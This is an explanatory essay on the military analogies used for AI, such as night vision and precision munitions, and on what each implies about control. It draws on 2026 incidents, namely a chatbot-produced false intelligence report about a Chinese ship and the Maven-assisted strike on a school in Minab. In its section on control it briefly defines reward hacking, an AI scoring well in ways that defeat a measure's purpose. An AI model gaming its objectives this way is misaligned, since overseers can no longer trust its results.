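# Military analogies for AI and what they imply about controlling it

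## How historical analogies work, and what controlling a weapon means

Military analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) explain it by comparing it to an older military technology. Defence officials, companies and analysts mainly compare it to night-vision equipment, precision munitions (bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target chosen by people), nuclear weapons and cyber operations. Each comparison implies a course of action. If AI is like night vision, armies should issue it widely and train soldiers to use it; if it is like a guided bomb, they should value it for its accuracy. The nuclear comparison suggests restricting who may have AI, and the cyber comparison suggests defending and patching it like other software. Each comparison also rests on a rarely stated assumption about how far people can control AI and who those people are.

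### From a known case to a new one

A historical analogy is an inference that because a new thing resembles an older one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. Psychologists divide this reasoning into retrieval, mapping and evaluation, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on analogy. A person recalls a familiar case, pairs the parts that play the same role in both cases, and fills gaps in their knowledge of the new case with what is true of the old one. For example, teachers explain electric current by comparing it with water in a pipe. Pressure corresponds to voltage and a narrow pipe to high resistance, so a pupil who knows that less water gets through a narrow pipe can infer that less current gets through a high resistance.

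That inference is sound because the same causal relation holds on both sides. The same comparison also supports a false inference, that current will pour out of a cut wire as water pours out of a cut pipe. In fact, cutting the wire stops the current. The mapping alone does not reveal this difference. Catching the error requires the last step, evaluation, and some knowledge of electricity that did not come from thinking about water.

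Retrieval is also a weak point, because people tend to recall cases that look like the new one on the surface. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), which the encyclopedia describes, participants had to argue persuasively about a scenario whose structure matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also looked like the film, 70 per cent drew on it, compared with 30 per cent when only the structure matched. Surface likeness can still be a useful guide, since things that look alike often work alike. People also get better at recalling cases that share only a structure as they gain expertise in a field.

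Two military devices can be similar on the surface, with the same rifle, user, budget and contractor, while their behaviour has quite different causes. An optical sight's behaviour depends on its lenses, while the behaviour of a program that marks figures in the sight as hostile depends on the examples its developers trained it on. People can easily take a comparison between the two literally because both are military equipment. *Thinking Through Historical Analogies* (2025), a study of how people made sense of the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes comparisons within a domain, such as one pandemic with another, from comparisons between domains, such as ventilators with wartime bombs. Listeners recognise comparisons between domains as figures of speech, but "AI is the next precision weapon" sounds like a comparison within one domain, whether or not the two technologies work alike.

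### What analogies do for decision-makers

The fullest study of analogies in foreign policy is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), about the Johnson administration's 1965 decisions to escalate the Vietnam War. Khong treats analogies as diagnostic devices that help leaders do six things: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a remedy, predict whether it will succeed, decide whether it is morally right, and see its dangers.

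President Johnson preferred to compare Vietnam with Korea. The United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea in 1949, the communists had attacked a year later, and American forces had to go back. By that comparison, Vietnam was another case of communist aggression, and leaving would only mean returning later to fight a harder war. Under-Secretary of State George Ball instead compared the war with France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu, and therefore predicted failure. Khong also found that Johnson's advisers chose precedents largely for their surface similarities, and the Korean comparison probably appealed to them partly because Korea and Vietnam are both in Asia.

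Scholars dispute whether such analogies shape decisions. Khong argued against the view that leaders use them solely to justify what they have already decided. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested the claim that historical lessons shape policy by examining the decisions of members of Congress during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1991, when hawks likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler and doves warned of another Vietnam. They reported a result contrary to much of the literature. The same doubt applies to analogies for AI. An official who compares AI with night vision may be reasoning from the older device, or may have already decided to buy AI and want a reassuring way to describe it. Even then, the comparison implies claims about the technology that can be true or false.

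### The experimental evidence

*Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, tested whether an irrelevant resemblance can sway judgement. In one experiment, 42 political science undergraduates recommended a response to an invented international crisis. The descriptions contained incidental reminders of the Second World War or of Vietnam, and the students' recommendations varied with the reminders. In two companion experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position, so their professional experience did not fully protect them. But the three experiments had only 74 participants in total, and the students faced no consequences for bad advice.

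Later researchers tested a related idea on real events, with weaker results. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had. Participants then read a made-up newspaper article in which the United States had been either uncompromising or conciliatory in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do next. If the lessons carried over, readers of the Versailles text should have expected Iran to respond worse to an uncompromising approach, and readers of the Munich text should have expected it to respond worse to a conciliatory one.

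The first study, of 132 mostly Belgian students, roughly showed this pattern. On a scale from –100 to 100, where higher scores meant more hope of peaceful behaviour, readers of the Versailles text averaged 7.7 after a conciliatory policy and –12.1 after an uncompromising one. Readers of the Munich text averaged –11.8 and –8.1 respectively. The second study repeated the design with 392 people in Britain, and the conciliatory policy scored six or seven points higher whichever text people had read. Across their four studies, Ghilani and colleagues found an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (d = –0.08). The effect was about three times as large (d = –0.24) among participants who knew less about the current situation. If the same holds for technology, comparisons should most affect people with little experience of AI, though none of these experiments was about technology.

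Analogies can also help a leader win support. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three survey experiments, with 4,444 respondents, that varied whether a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy. The share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with an analogy than without one. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. They therefore seem less persuasive than the literature on Munich and Vietnam might suggest.

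To avoid bad analogies, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wanted government staff to list what was known, what was unclear and what was presumed before anyone used a precedent. *When the world's at stake*, from War on the Rocks, describes this method. When people compare AI to older weapons, many of their presumptions are about control.

### Four questions about control

Controllability is how far people can make a system do what they intend, predict what it will do, stop it, and decide who may use it. Assessing these four abilities requires different kinds of evidence.

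1. Does the system do what its makers and operators meant? To answer this, someone must first establish what they meant, and then compare it with what the system does.
2. Can people foresee its behaviour? Armed forces rely here on test and evaluation, the trials they run to decide whether a system works and is safe to field.
3. Can people stop it? That depends on whether they notice a problem in time and have some working means of intervening, such as a switch or a radio link.
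4. Who has authority over its use? The answer lies in law, in the chain of command and, where a company supplies the system, in the contract.

The answers can differ widely for a single weapon, such as a buried anti-personnel mine. It explodes under pressure, as its makers intended. An engineer can predict very accurately what weight will set it off, but not who will step on it. Once soldiers have buried it, nobody can call it back from a distance, and the officer who ordered the minefield has no further say in whom it kills. Calling the mine "controllable" or "uncontrollable" would hide most of these differences. Many militaries try to secure the third and fourth kinds of control by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. This does little for the first two kinds, because the person may approve a recommendation without knowing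 how the system arrived at it.

Two technical terms describe ways AI can go wrong on the first and second questions. Both problems arise because developers mostly build modern AI by setting a measure of success and letting a training process adjust the system until it scores well, rather than by writing out rules for its behaviour.

*Goal misspecification* is a mismatch between the goal developers give a system, or train it on, and what they or its operators want. A call centre that rates its staff by how quickly they finish calls may find that they hang up on customers with difficult problems. The staff are meeting the target, but the target is a poor measure of whether they help people. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. More testing against the same measure will not expose the fault, because the system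 is doing well by that measure.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from training, from the scale of a system, or from interactions between systems. On a motorway, for example, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the cars stand still, although there has been no accident and no driver wanted a jam. Inspecting each car would not have revealed the jam. Emergent behaviour can be useful or harmful, and researchers may disagree about whether they have seen it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one such dispute. Webb and colleagues (2023) credited the early language model GPT-3 with an emergent ability to solve analogy problems, but Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied that GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems outside their training data.

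### The range of possible comparisons

The four military comparisons are among many that people have made for AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, catalogued 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), and grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side-effects it has. They include brains, demons, electricity, steroids and environmental pollution. Nuclear weapons, a prominent comparison in defence debates, appear under "critical strategic asset", which is one of the 55 entries. The general public also compares AI to many things, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) drew on metaphors collected from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

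Maas also noted what each description draws policymakers' attention to. The table lists seven descriptions that bear on military use, and its right-hand column adds the question about control that each raises most directly.

| Description of AI | What it draws attention to | Question about control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reliability and engineering | Does it do what people meant? |
| Optimization process | Wrong targets or measures; reward hacking | Does it do what people meant? |
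| Complex adaptive system | Unpredictability, emergent effects, accidents | Can people foresee its behaviour? |
| Vulnerable attack surface | Hacking, spoofing and deceptive inputs | Can people foresee its behaviour? |
| Autonomous system | Degrees of independence from human control; gaps in accountability | Can people stop it? |
| Weapon | Laws of war, human dignity, proliferation | Who has authority over its use? |
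| Critical strategic asset (nuclear weapons) | Races between states; global proliferation | Who has authority over its use? |

The terms "optimization process" and "complex adaptive system", which draw attention to goal misspecification and emergent behaviour, come from engineering and the study of complex systems. Neither term names a weapon or brings to mind anything a minister or a general would recognise from experience.

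The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. Lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Maas points out in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI that each comparison leads to a different view of whether international humanitarian law permits these weapons. He warns that a comparison may miss a key trait of the technology or credit it with one it lacks, and that choosing one comparison hides the fact that others were available. He also holds that an analogy cannot in a sense be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a comparison as a whole, but evidence can refute particular conclusions people draw from it, such as "we can test this as we test a missile".

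The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, tried to do without precedents. The executive summary of its *Final Report* (2021) begins, "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on national security." The commission rejected comparisons with a stealth bomber, the race to the moon and even electricity. But it then quoted Thomas Edison on electricity to describe the future of AI, and it recommended a second National Defense Education Act, named after the law that Congress passed in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

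The commissioners acknowledged that leaders will not adopt AI systems, and operators will not use them, if the systems routinely fail to work as designed or behave unpredictably, and they asked for better testing. But they also judged that the Pentagon's existing weapons reviews, targeting procedures, protocols for autonomous weapons, and ethical principles for AI could ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable AI weapons. Part of that confidence rests on an unstated analogy between AI and earlier weapons, which assumes that the procedures used to control those weapons will also work for AI.

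## Night vision: AI as equipment that helps soldiers see

Night-vision equipment lets soldiers see in the dark, but they still decide what to do. People who regard military AI as an aid to perception likewise expect software to find and sort information and a person to act on it. Officials and companies seldom compare AI with night vision outright. More often they say AI improves soldiers' awareness of their surroundings, complements human judgement, or gives commanders "decision advantage", which means understanding a situation and acting on it before the enemy does.

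Manufacturers are also combining night vision and AI in the same equipment. L3Harris (2025), which makes night-vision goggles, markets its devices as "advanced situational awareness systems" that connect soldiers with drones and command networks and support AI-enabled decisions. According to *Own the Night or Die* (2026), an essay by John Spencer for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence company Anduril is developing headsets that combine low-light imaging, graphics laid over the wearer's view, and AI that helps with detection and identification. L3Harris also wants to use the wearer as a sensor for the rest of the force, which would mean that people elsewhere act on information from the goggles without having seen the scene.

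### The case for the comparison

Much military use of AI fits this description. The United States collects far more raw intelligence than its analysts can read. If a program picks 50 photographs out of a million for an analyst to examine, it adds information without making any decisions, and the analyst can discard any photograph that turns out to be irrelevant. Armed forces know how to manage such equipment. They issue it widely, teach people its limits, and hold the user responsible for the consequences.

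The history of night fighting also suggests that an army gains as much from training as from the device. Raymond (2017) recounts in *'We Own the Night'* that the United States, Britain and Germany built the first night-vision systems during the Second World War. An infrared spotlight, sometimes large enough to need a truck, lit the target with light invisible to the naked eye, and a soldier watched through a battery-powered sniperscope. In Vietnam, American troops used starlight scopes, which amplified moonlight and starlight about a thousand times and so needed no spotlight. By the Gulf War of 1991, US forces could fight around the clock against Iraqi troops who had no comparable equipment. "We own the night," the former navy secretary John Lehman told Congress that year.

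The lead in hardware then shrank. Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters bought older devices on the black market, some Islamic State fighters obtained their own, and by 2017 Walmart stocked dozens of night-vision scopes. The United States restricted exports, but ITT, a Pentagon contractor, paid a fine for selling sensitive technology to China, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In 2014 the Defense Department described the American advantage at night as "eroded". Michael Grove, then acting head of the Army's night-vision directorate, told Raymond that he was not sure he would use that word, though he accepted that potential adversaries had improved.

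Most armies that acquired the goggles still did not learn to fight large battles in the dark. Spencer notes that major ground operations at night were rare in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, in Ukraine, and in Israel's campaign in Gaza. He attributes the remaining American advantage to decades of practice, and the United States learned slowly. In the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, a helicopter flying in poor visibility hit a transport aircraft, killing eight servicemembers. In Panama in 1989, US troops fired on their own side during night assaults. Spencer is arguing for more night training, and other causes, such as drones with thermal cameras, may also discourage armies from moving after dark. But large night attacks were rare in all three wars even though goggles were available, which is fair evidence that owning them is not enough to make an army fight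 this way.

If AI follows the same course as night vision, any lead in the technology will be temporary, and the armies that practise most with it will benefit most. The first part of that prediction already looks sound. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using its Claude models to gather information on US naval forces and build targeting material. This actor used a commercial American product and did not need the black market, which the Taliban had relied on for night-vision goggles.

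The lesson about training is harder to apply to AI. A soldier who practises with goggles in moonlight, smoke and rain learns how the picture degrades, and it will degrade in the same way in battle. Practice with an AI system is less informative if the supplier later changes the model, or if the system's wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

### Amplifying and interpreting

*Seeing around corners* (Aylward, 2018), an account for the US Army, explains the two basic methods that night-vision devices use. Image intensification amplifies the light already present, and thermal imaging detects differences in heat between an object and its background. In an intensifier, faint light strikes a surface that releases electrons, the tube multiplies those electrons, and they hit a screen, which glows. A bright spot on the screen therefore corresponds to a bright spot in the scene, but the process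 doesn't identify the object.

When an intensifier works badly, the user can usually tell. Too little light makes the picture grainy, and a bright lamp can wash it out. The user may still misjudge a distance or mistake a friend for an enemy, but the poor picture is a warning. The user does not always get one. Once enemy troops had their own infrared viewers in the Second World War, they could see the beam of an American spotlight, and the American soldier could not tell this from his sight.

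An AI classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, works differently:

1. Developers collect many images and have people label them, for example as "armed" or "unarmed".
2. A training process adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the human ones.
3. In the field, the program calculates a score for each category from the new image.
4. The display shows the highest-scoring category, perhaps as a red box around a figure.

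If the training images included no farmers carrying hoes, the program may label a farmer with a hoe as armed, and the box around him will be just as sharp as the box around a man with a rifle. Grove described to Raymond a future goggle that would let a soldier magnify the area around a distant rock, to tell a child playing ball from an insurgent planting a bomb. Magnification gives the soldier a better look at the figure, but a soldier in a hurry may accept a classifier's answer without looking any further.

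Even a very accurate program can raise mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and that a screening program correctly classifies 99 per cent of ships with such parts and 99 per cent of ships without them. If a navy screened all 10,000 ships, the program would probably flag the one with the parts, but also about 100 others, so only about one alarm in 101 would be correct. Human analysts have the same problem, but AI lets them screen many more ships and so generate many more false alarms.

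Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, interpret differently, by generating text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train them to answer accurately, but a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so readers don't get the warning that a grainy picture gives. Designers can reduce the problem by displaying a confidence score, though this helps only if the score matches how often the system is right. They can also link each statement to its source, which helps only if someone follows the link, or train the model to decline when the evidence is weak.

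With AI, the picture in some night-vision devices also depends partly on interpretation. The US Army and Air Force have tested AI software from the Californian company Deepnight that makes night-vision systems more sensitive, most recently in April 2026, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI algorithm to support missions in low-light scenarios* (2026). A program that has learned to clean up dark images can fill in detail that the sensor barely recorded. It could in principle produce a clear picture that is wrong, and a soldier used to older goggles would trust the picture because it was clear.

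### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

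The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. Next, the analyst had AI write up this answer in the format that intelligence reports normally follow. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and halted the operation.

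CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread an ambiguous entry, combined facts about two different cargoes, or invented a detail. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One of the four sources said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

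People made every decision in this sequence. An analyst asked a chatbot and circulated its answer, and other people acted on the report. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that this happened "under direct human supervision". He contrasts the incident with the technology industry's fear of AI that acts against human wishes, and argues that the Defense Department's use of AI deserves more of the attention that fear receives. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, likewise argued in The Guardian that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The incident supports their concern about unreliable AI, but it is not evidence either way about the likelihood of danger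 from superintelligence.

The incident is a problem for the night-vision comparison because the arrangement that is supposed to make such equipment safe was in place. A person looking through a goggle sees a version of the scene, but the people preparing to board the ship had a written conclusion, and its familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. The chatbot introduced the error, and the second use of AI made it harder to notice. A human clerk could have typed up the same false finding, but might also have asked where it came from.

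Accounts of the incident differ on who made the mistake. CNN attributed the misidentification to the chatbot, while a summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed it to the analyst. If a soldier misreads the image in night-vision goggles, the error is the soldier's. Here the software supplied the interpretation and the analyst adopted it, so both descriptions are defensible.

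Supporters of the comparison can correctly reply that human analysts also write false reports, and that people caught this one before anyone boarded the ship. One incident cannot show that AI makes intelligence less reliable overall. That would require comparing the error rates of reports written with and without AI. But the check that caught the false report came very late, and an operation has little margin for error if it depends on officials re-examining the evidence while aircraft are in the air.

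### Overreliance on machine advice

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequately checking it. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation system past the signs and down a closed road, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alarm.

Greater accuracy does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. People soon learn to check everything if a tool is wrong half the time, but an analyst whose tool is wrong once in 500 times may do hundreds of checks that find nothing and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. The analyst is then more likely to miss the rare error. Time pressure makes this worse, because checking an answer properly can take as long as working it out without AI.

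For the same reason, a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard when a system interprets than when it amplifies. Approval is a real check only if the person has evidence other than the machine's conclusion. Raymond relates how John Kerry, the future senator, watched boats land through a starlight scope in Vietnam before he and his crew fired a flare, which let them see the whole scene without relying on the scope. In the ship case, the officials had a similar check when they examined the intelligence underlying the report just before the planned boarding.

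The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI address part of the problem by requiring military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and by making personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement over its use. But the officials discovered the chatbot's role only after they investigated, so in practice the report was not traceable for its first readers. CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Meanwhile, the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster.

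Spencer's emphasis on training suggests one remedy, if the training includes failures. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners regularly practice finding threats and learn at once whether they missed one. Armed forces could similarly plant errors in AI-generated reports during exercises and measure how many the analysts and commanders catch. They could also require each report to mark the passages that AI produced and link every important claim to the original intelligence, so that a reader can check the manifest before aircraft take off.

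## Precision munitions: AI as a more accurate weapon

People who compare AI with precision munitions see it as the next stage in a long improvement in the accuracy of weapons. Guided bombs and missiles let armed forces destroy a target with one or two weapons when it once took hundreds. Supporters of the comparison expect AI to help armed forces hit the right targets faster, with less harm to people nearby. The comparison also suggests that people can control AI closely, since a guided weapon usually goes where they send it.

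### From guided bombs to AI

American strategists use "offset" to mean making up for an enemy's larger forces with better technology. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's advantage in troops and tanks. The nuclear threat became less convincing once the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to guided munitions, a policy now known as the second offset.

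A Pentagon official recounted this history in the Department of Defense speech *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*. In 1944, about half the bombs dropped by the US Eighth Air Force landed more than 3,500 feet from the target. Nuclear blasts were so large that such misses didn't matter, whereas guided weapons made the misses smaller. In 1975, a Pentagon planning study recommended conventional weapons with "near zero miss". The research agency DARPA then ran a demonstration called Assault Breaker, which combined an airborne radar, a ground station to process its data, and missiles that released smaller anti-tank weapons. In the last test, these weapons scored five direct hits on five stationary tanks. The 1991 Gulf War was the first large campaign to use guided weapons in this way, although the Air Force and Navy had largely expected to rely mostly on unguided bombs.

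The official then called for a third offset, based on AI and autonomy, and defined autonomy as "the delegation of decision-making authority". In the same speech, the official divided a "battle network" into sensors, a command system and weapons. Guidance improved the weapons, but AI mostly goes into the sensors and the command system, where people work out what they are looking at and decide what to attack. AI does a different job from guidance, so the success of guided bombs is weak evidence that AI will succeed.

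A better argument for treating guided weapons and AI as one development is that speed may always have been part of the aim. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, argued at the end of the Cold War that new technology was causing a "revolution in military affairs". According to Drone Wars' *The Datafication of War* (2026), he foresaw networks of sensors and weapons that would greatly shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

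In September 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper, a Gulf War veteran, cited smart bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS as evidence that whoever first masters a new technology often keeps an advantage for years. In the same speech, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he said that AI, "unlike advanced munitions", was "in a league of its own" because it could change almost everything from the back office to the front lines. He also said that the department was approaching AI as it had earlier breakthroughs, with rigorous standards for testing and fielding, which assumes that such standards suit AI too. He did not say that AI would be as accurate or as controllable as a smart bomb. The Washington Examiner's *Embracing AI*, which quotes Esper, made a broader comparison, predicting that AI would change war as profoundly as smart bombs and GPS had.

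### Measuring accuracy

The best argument for the comparison is that guidance made bombing more discriminating, and that armed forces could measure the improvement. The standard measure is *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the shots land. A defence ministry can write a CEP into a contract, test-fire the missiles, and reject the design if they scatter too widely.

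CEP also lets planners estimate how often a weapon will land close enough. Suppose that shots scatter equally in all directions, and that the errors along each axis follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that a shot lands within a distance r of the aim point is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). This chance is one half when r equals the CEP, so the CEP is about 1.18σ. Substituting the CEP for σ gives:

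P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

For a missile with a CEP of 10 metres, half the shots land within 10 metres, about 94 per cent (1 − 2^(−4)) land within 20 metres, and 99.8 per cent land within 30 metres.

Firing (CEP/r)² independent shots gives an even chance that at least one lands within r of the target. With the 1944 CEP of 3,500 feet, or about 1,070 metres, an air force would have needed roughly 2,800 bombs for an even chance of putting one within 20 metres of a target. This estimate is rough because bombs fell in clusters. Nearly all of those bombs would have landed on something else, so guidance spared many people who lived near targets.

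Even so, missile accuracy became an accepted fact only after decades of argument. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that technical progress did not inevitably make missiles more accurate. Engineers and military organisations had to want accuracy, pay for it and persuade others that they had achieved it. The US Air Force needed high accuracy because it planned to attack Soviet missile silos, while the Navy needed less for its early submarine missiles, which threatened cities. Critics also doubted that the Air Force's tests showed how accurate its missiles would be in a nuclear war, because the test missiles flew from California towards a Pacific atoll, whereas wartime missiles would have flown over the Arctic.

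MacKenzie found that people's confidence in missile accuracy figures depended on how close they were to the work. The engineers who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and opponents of the missile programmes distrusted the figures. People in between, such as officials who were committed to a programme and relied on its figures without having produced them, were the most confident. He called this the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is lowest in the middle.

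CEP also leaves out the size of the explosion, which matters to people on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2010, the F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell saw fighters in a town firing on an American convoy. He decided not to bomb them because his 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings, he recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Greater accuracy would not have solved that problem.

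The other omission is whether anyone should have aimed at that point. A bomber crew in 1944 that mistook a school for a barracks would probably have missed it, but a missile with a CEP of 10 metres will almost certainly hit it. Better guidance cannot make up for choosing the wrong target. If 1 per cent of 1,000 approved targets are wrong, the list contains ten wrong targets however accurate the missiles are.

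Such mistakes are older than military AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence, killing three people. The CIA director, George Tenet, later told Congress that maintenance of intelligence databases had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

### Maven and the choice of targets

The main American system for AI-assisted targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video and other intelligence. Maven helps people select targets, whereas Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, mainly concerns weapons that can select targets themselves.

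CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the process:

1. Maven gathers data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or reject the labels.
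3. The user picks a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Maven also uses large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents and answer questions. CSIS estimates that Maven let the United States strike ten times as many targets as before, with more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

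The clearest public evidence of Maven's performance concerns labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The results do not show how often the smaller cell picked the right targets, nor do they test CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour.

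Some older figures do measure how often Maven is right. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then. But these percentages are harder to interpret than a CEP, because they depend on which objects the testers chose and how visible they were.

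A correct identification can also be the wrong basis for an attack. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from that who was in it.

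### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room.

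The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Seven buildings on the site were hit in what looked like a precision strike, according to NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). Judged only by how close the weapons landed to their aim points, the attack was probably a success. But a wall separated the school from the rest of the base by mid-2015, and satellite images from 2018 onward show murals on its outer walls, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

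Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, but the Pentagon has not published them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The accounts broadly agree that the target information was out of date, but differ on why nobody corrected it before the strike. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Bloomberg reported in September that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

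**Human analysts.** *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers shortly before the strike would have had no reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Albergotti adds that an internet search might have prevented the disaster, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

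In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the deadly strike on a school in Minab. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg's September report drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter piece. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence,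 but it did not in this case. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings it describes, in which overreliance on AI is one of several causes. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target. Maven's involvement would not show this either. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so it was also involved in the many that hit what commanders intended.

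The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, people ignored software warnings, while in the other, they expected a warning that never came. The accounts may concern different programs, or the warnings may have been general reminders about old data rather than alerts about Minab. The fix depends on what went wrong. If officers overrode warnings, commanders need to slow down or enforce the checks. If officers misunderstood what Maven does, they need training and the software needs new functions. Palantir has since added tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed.

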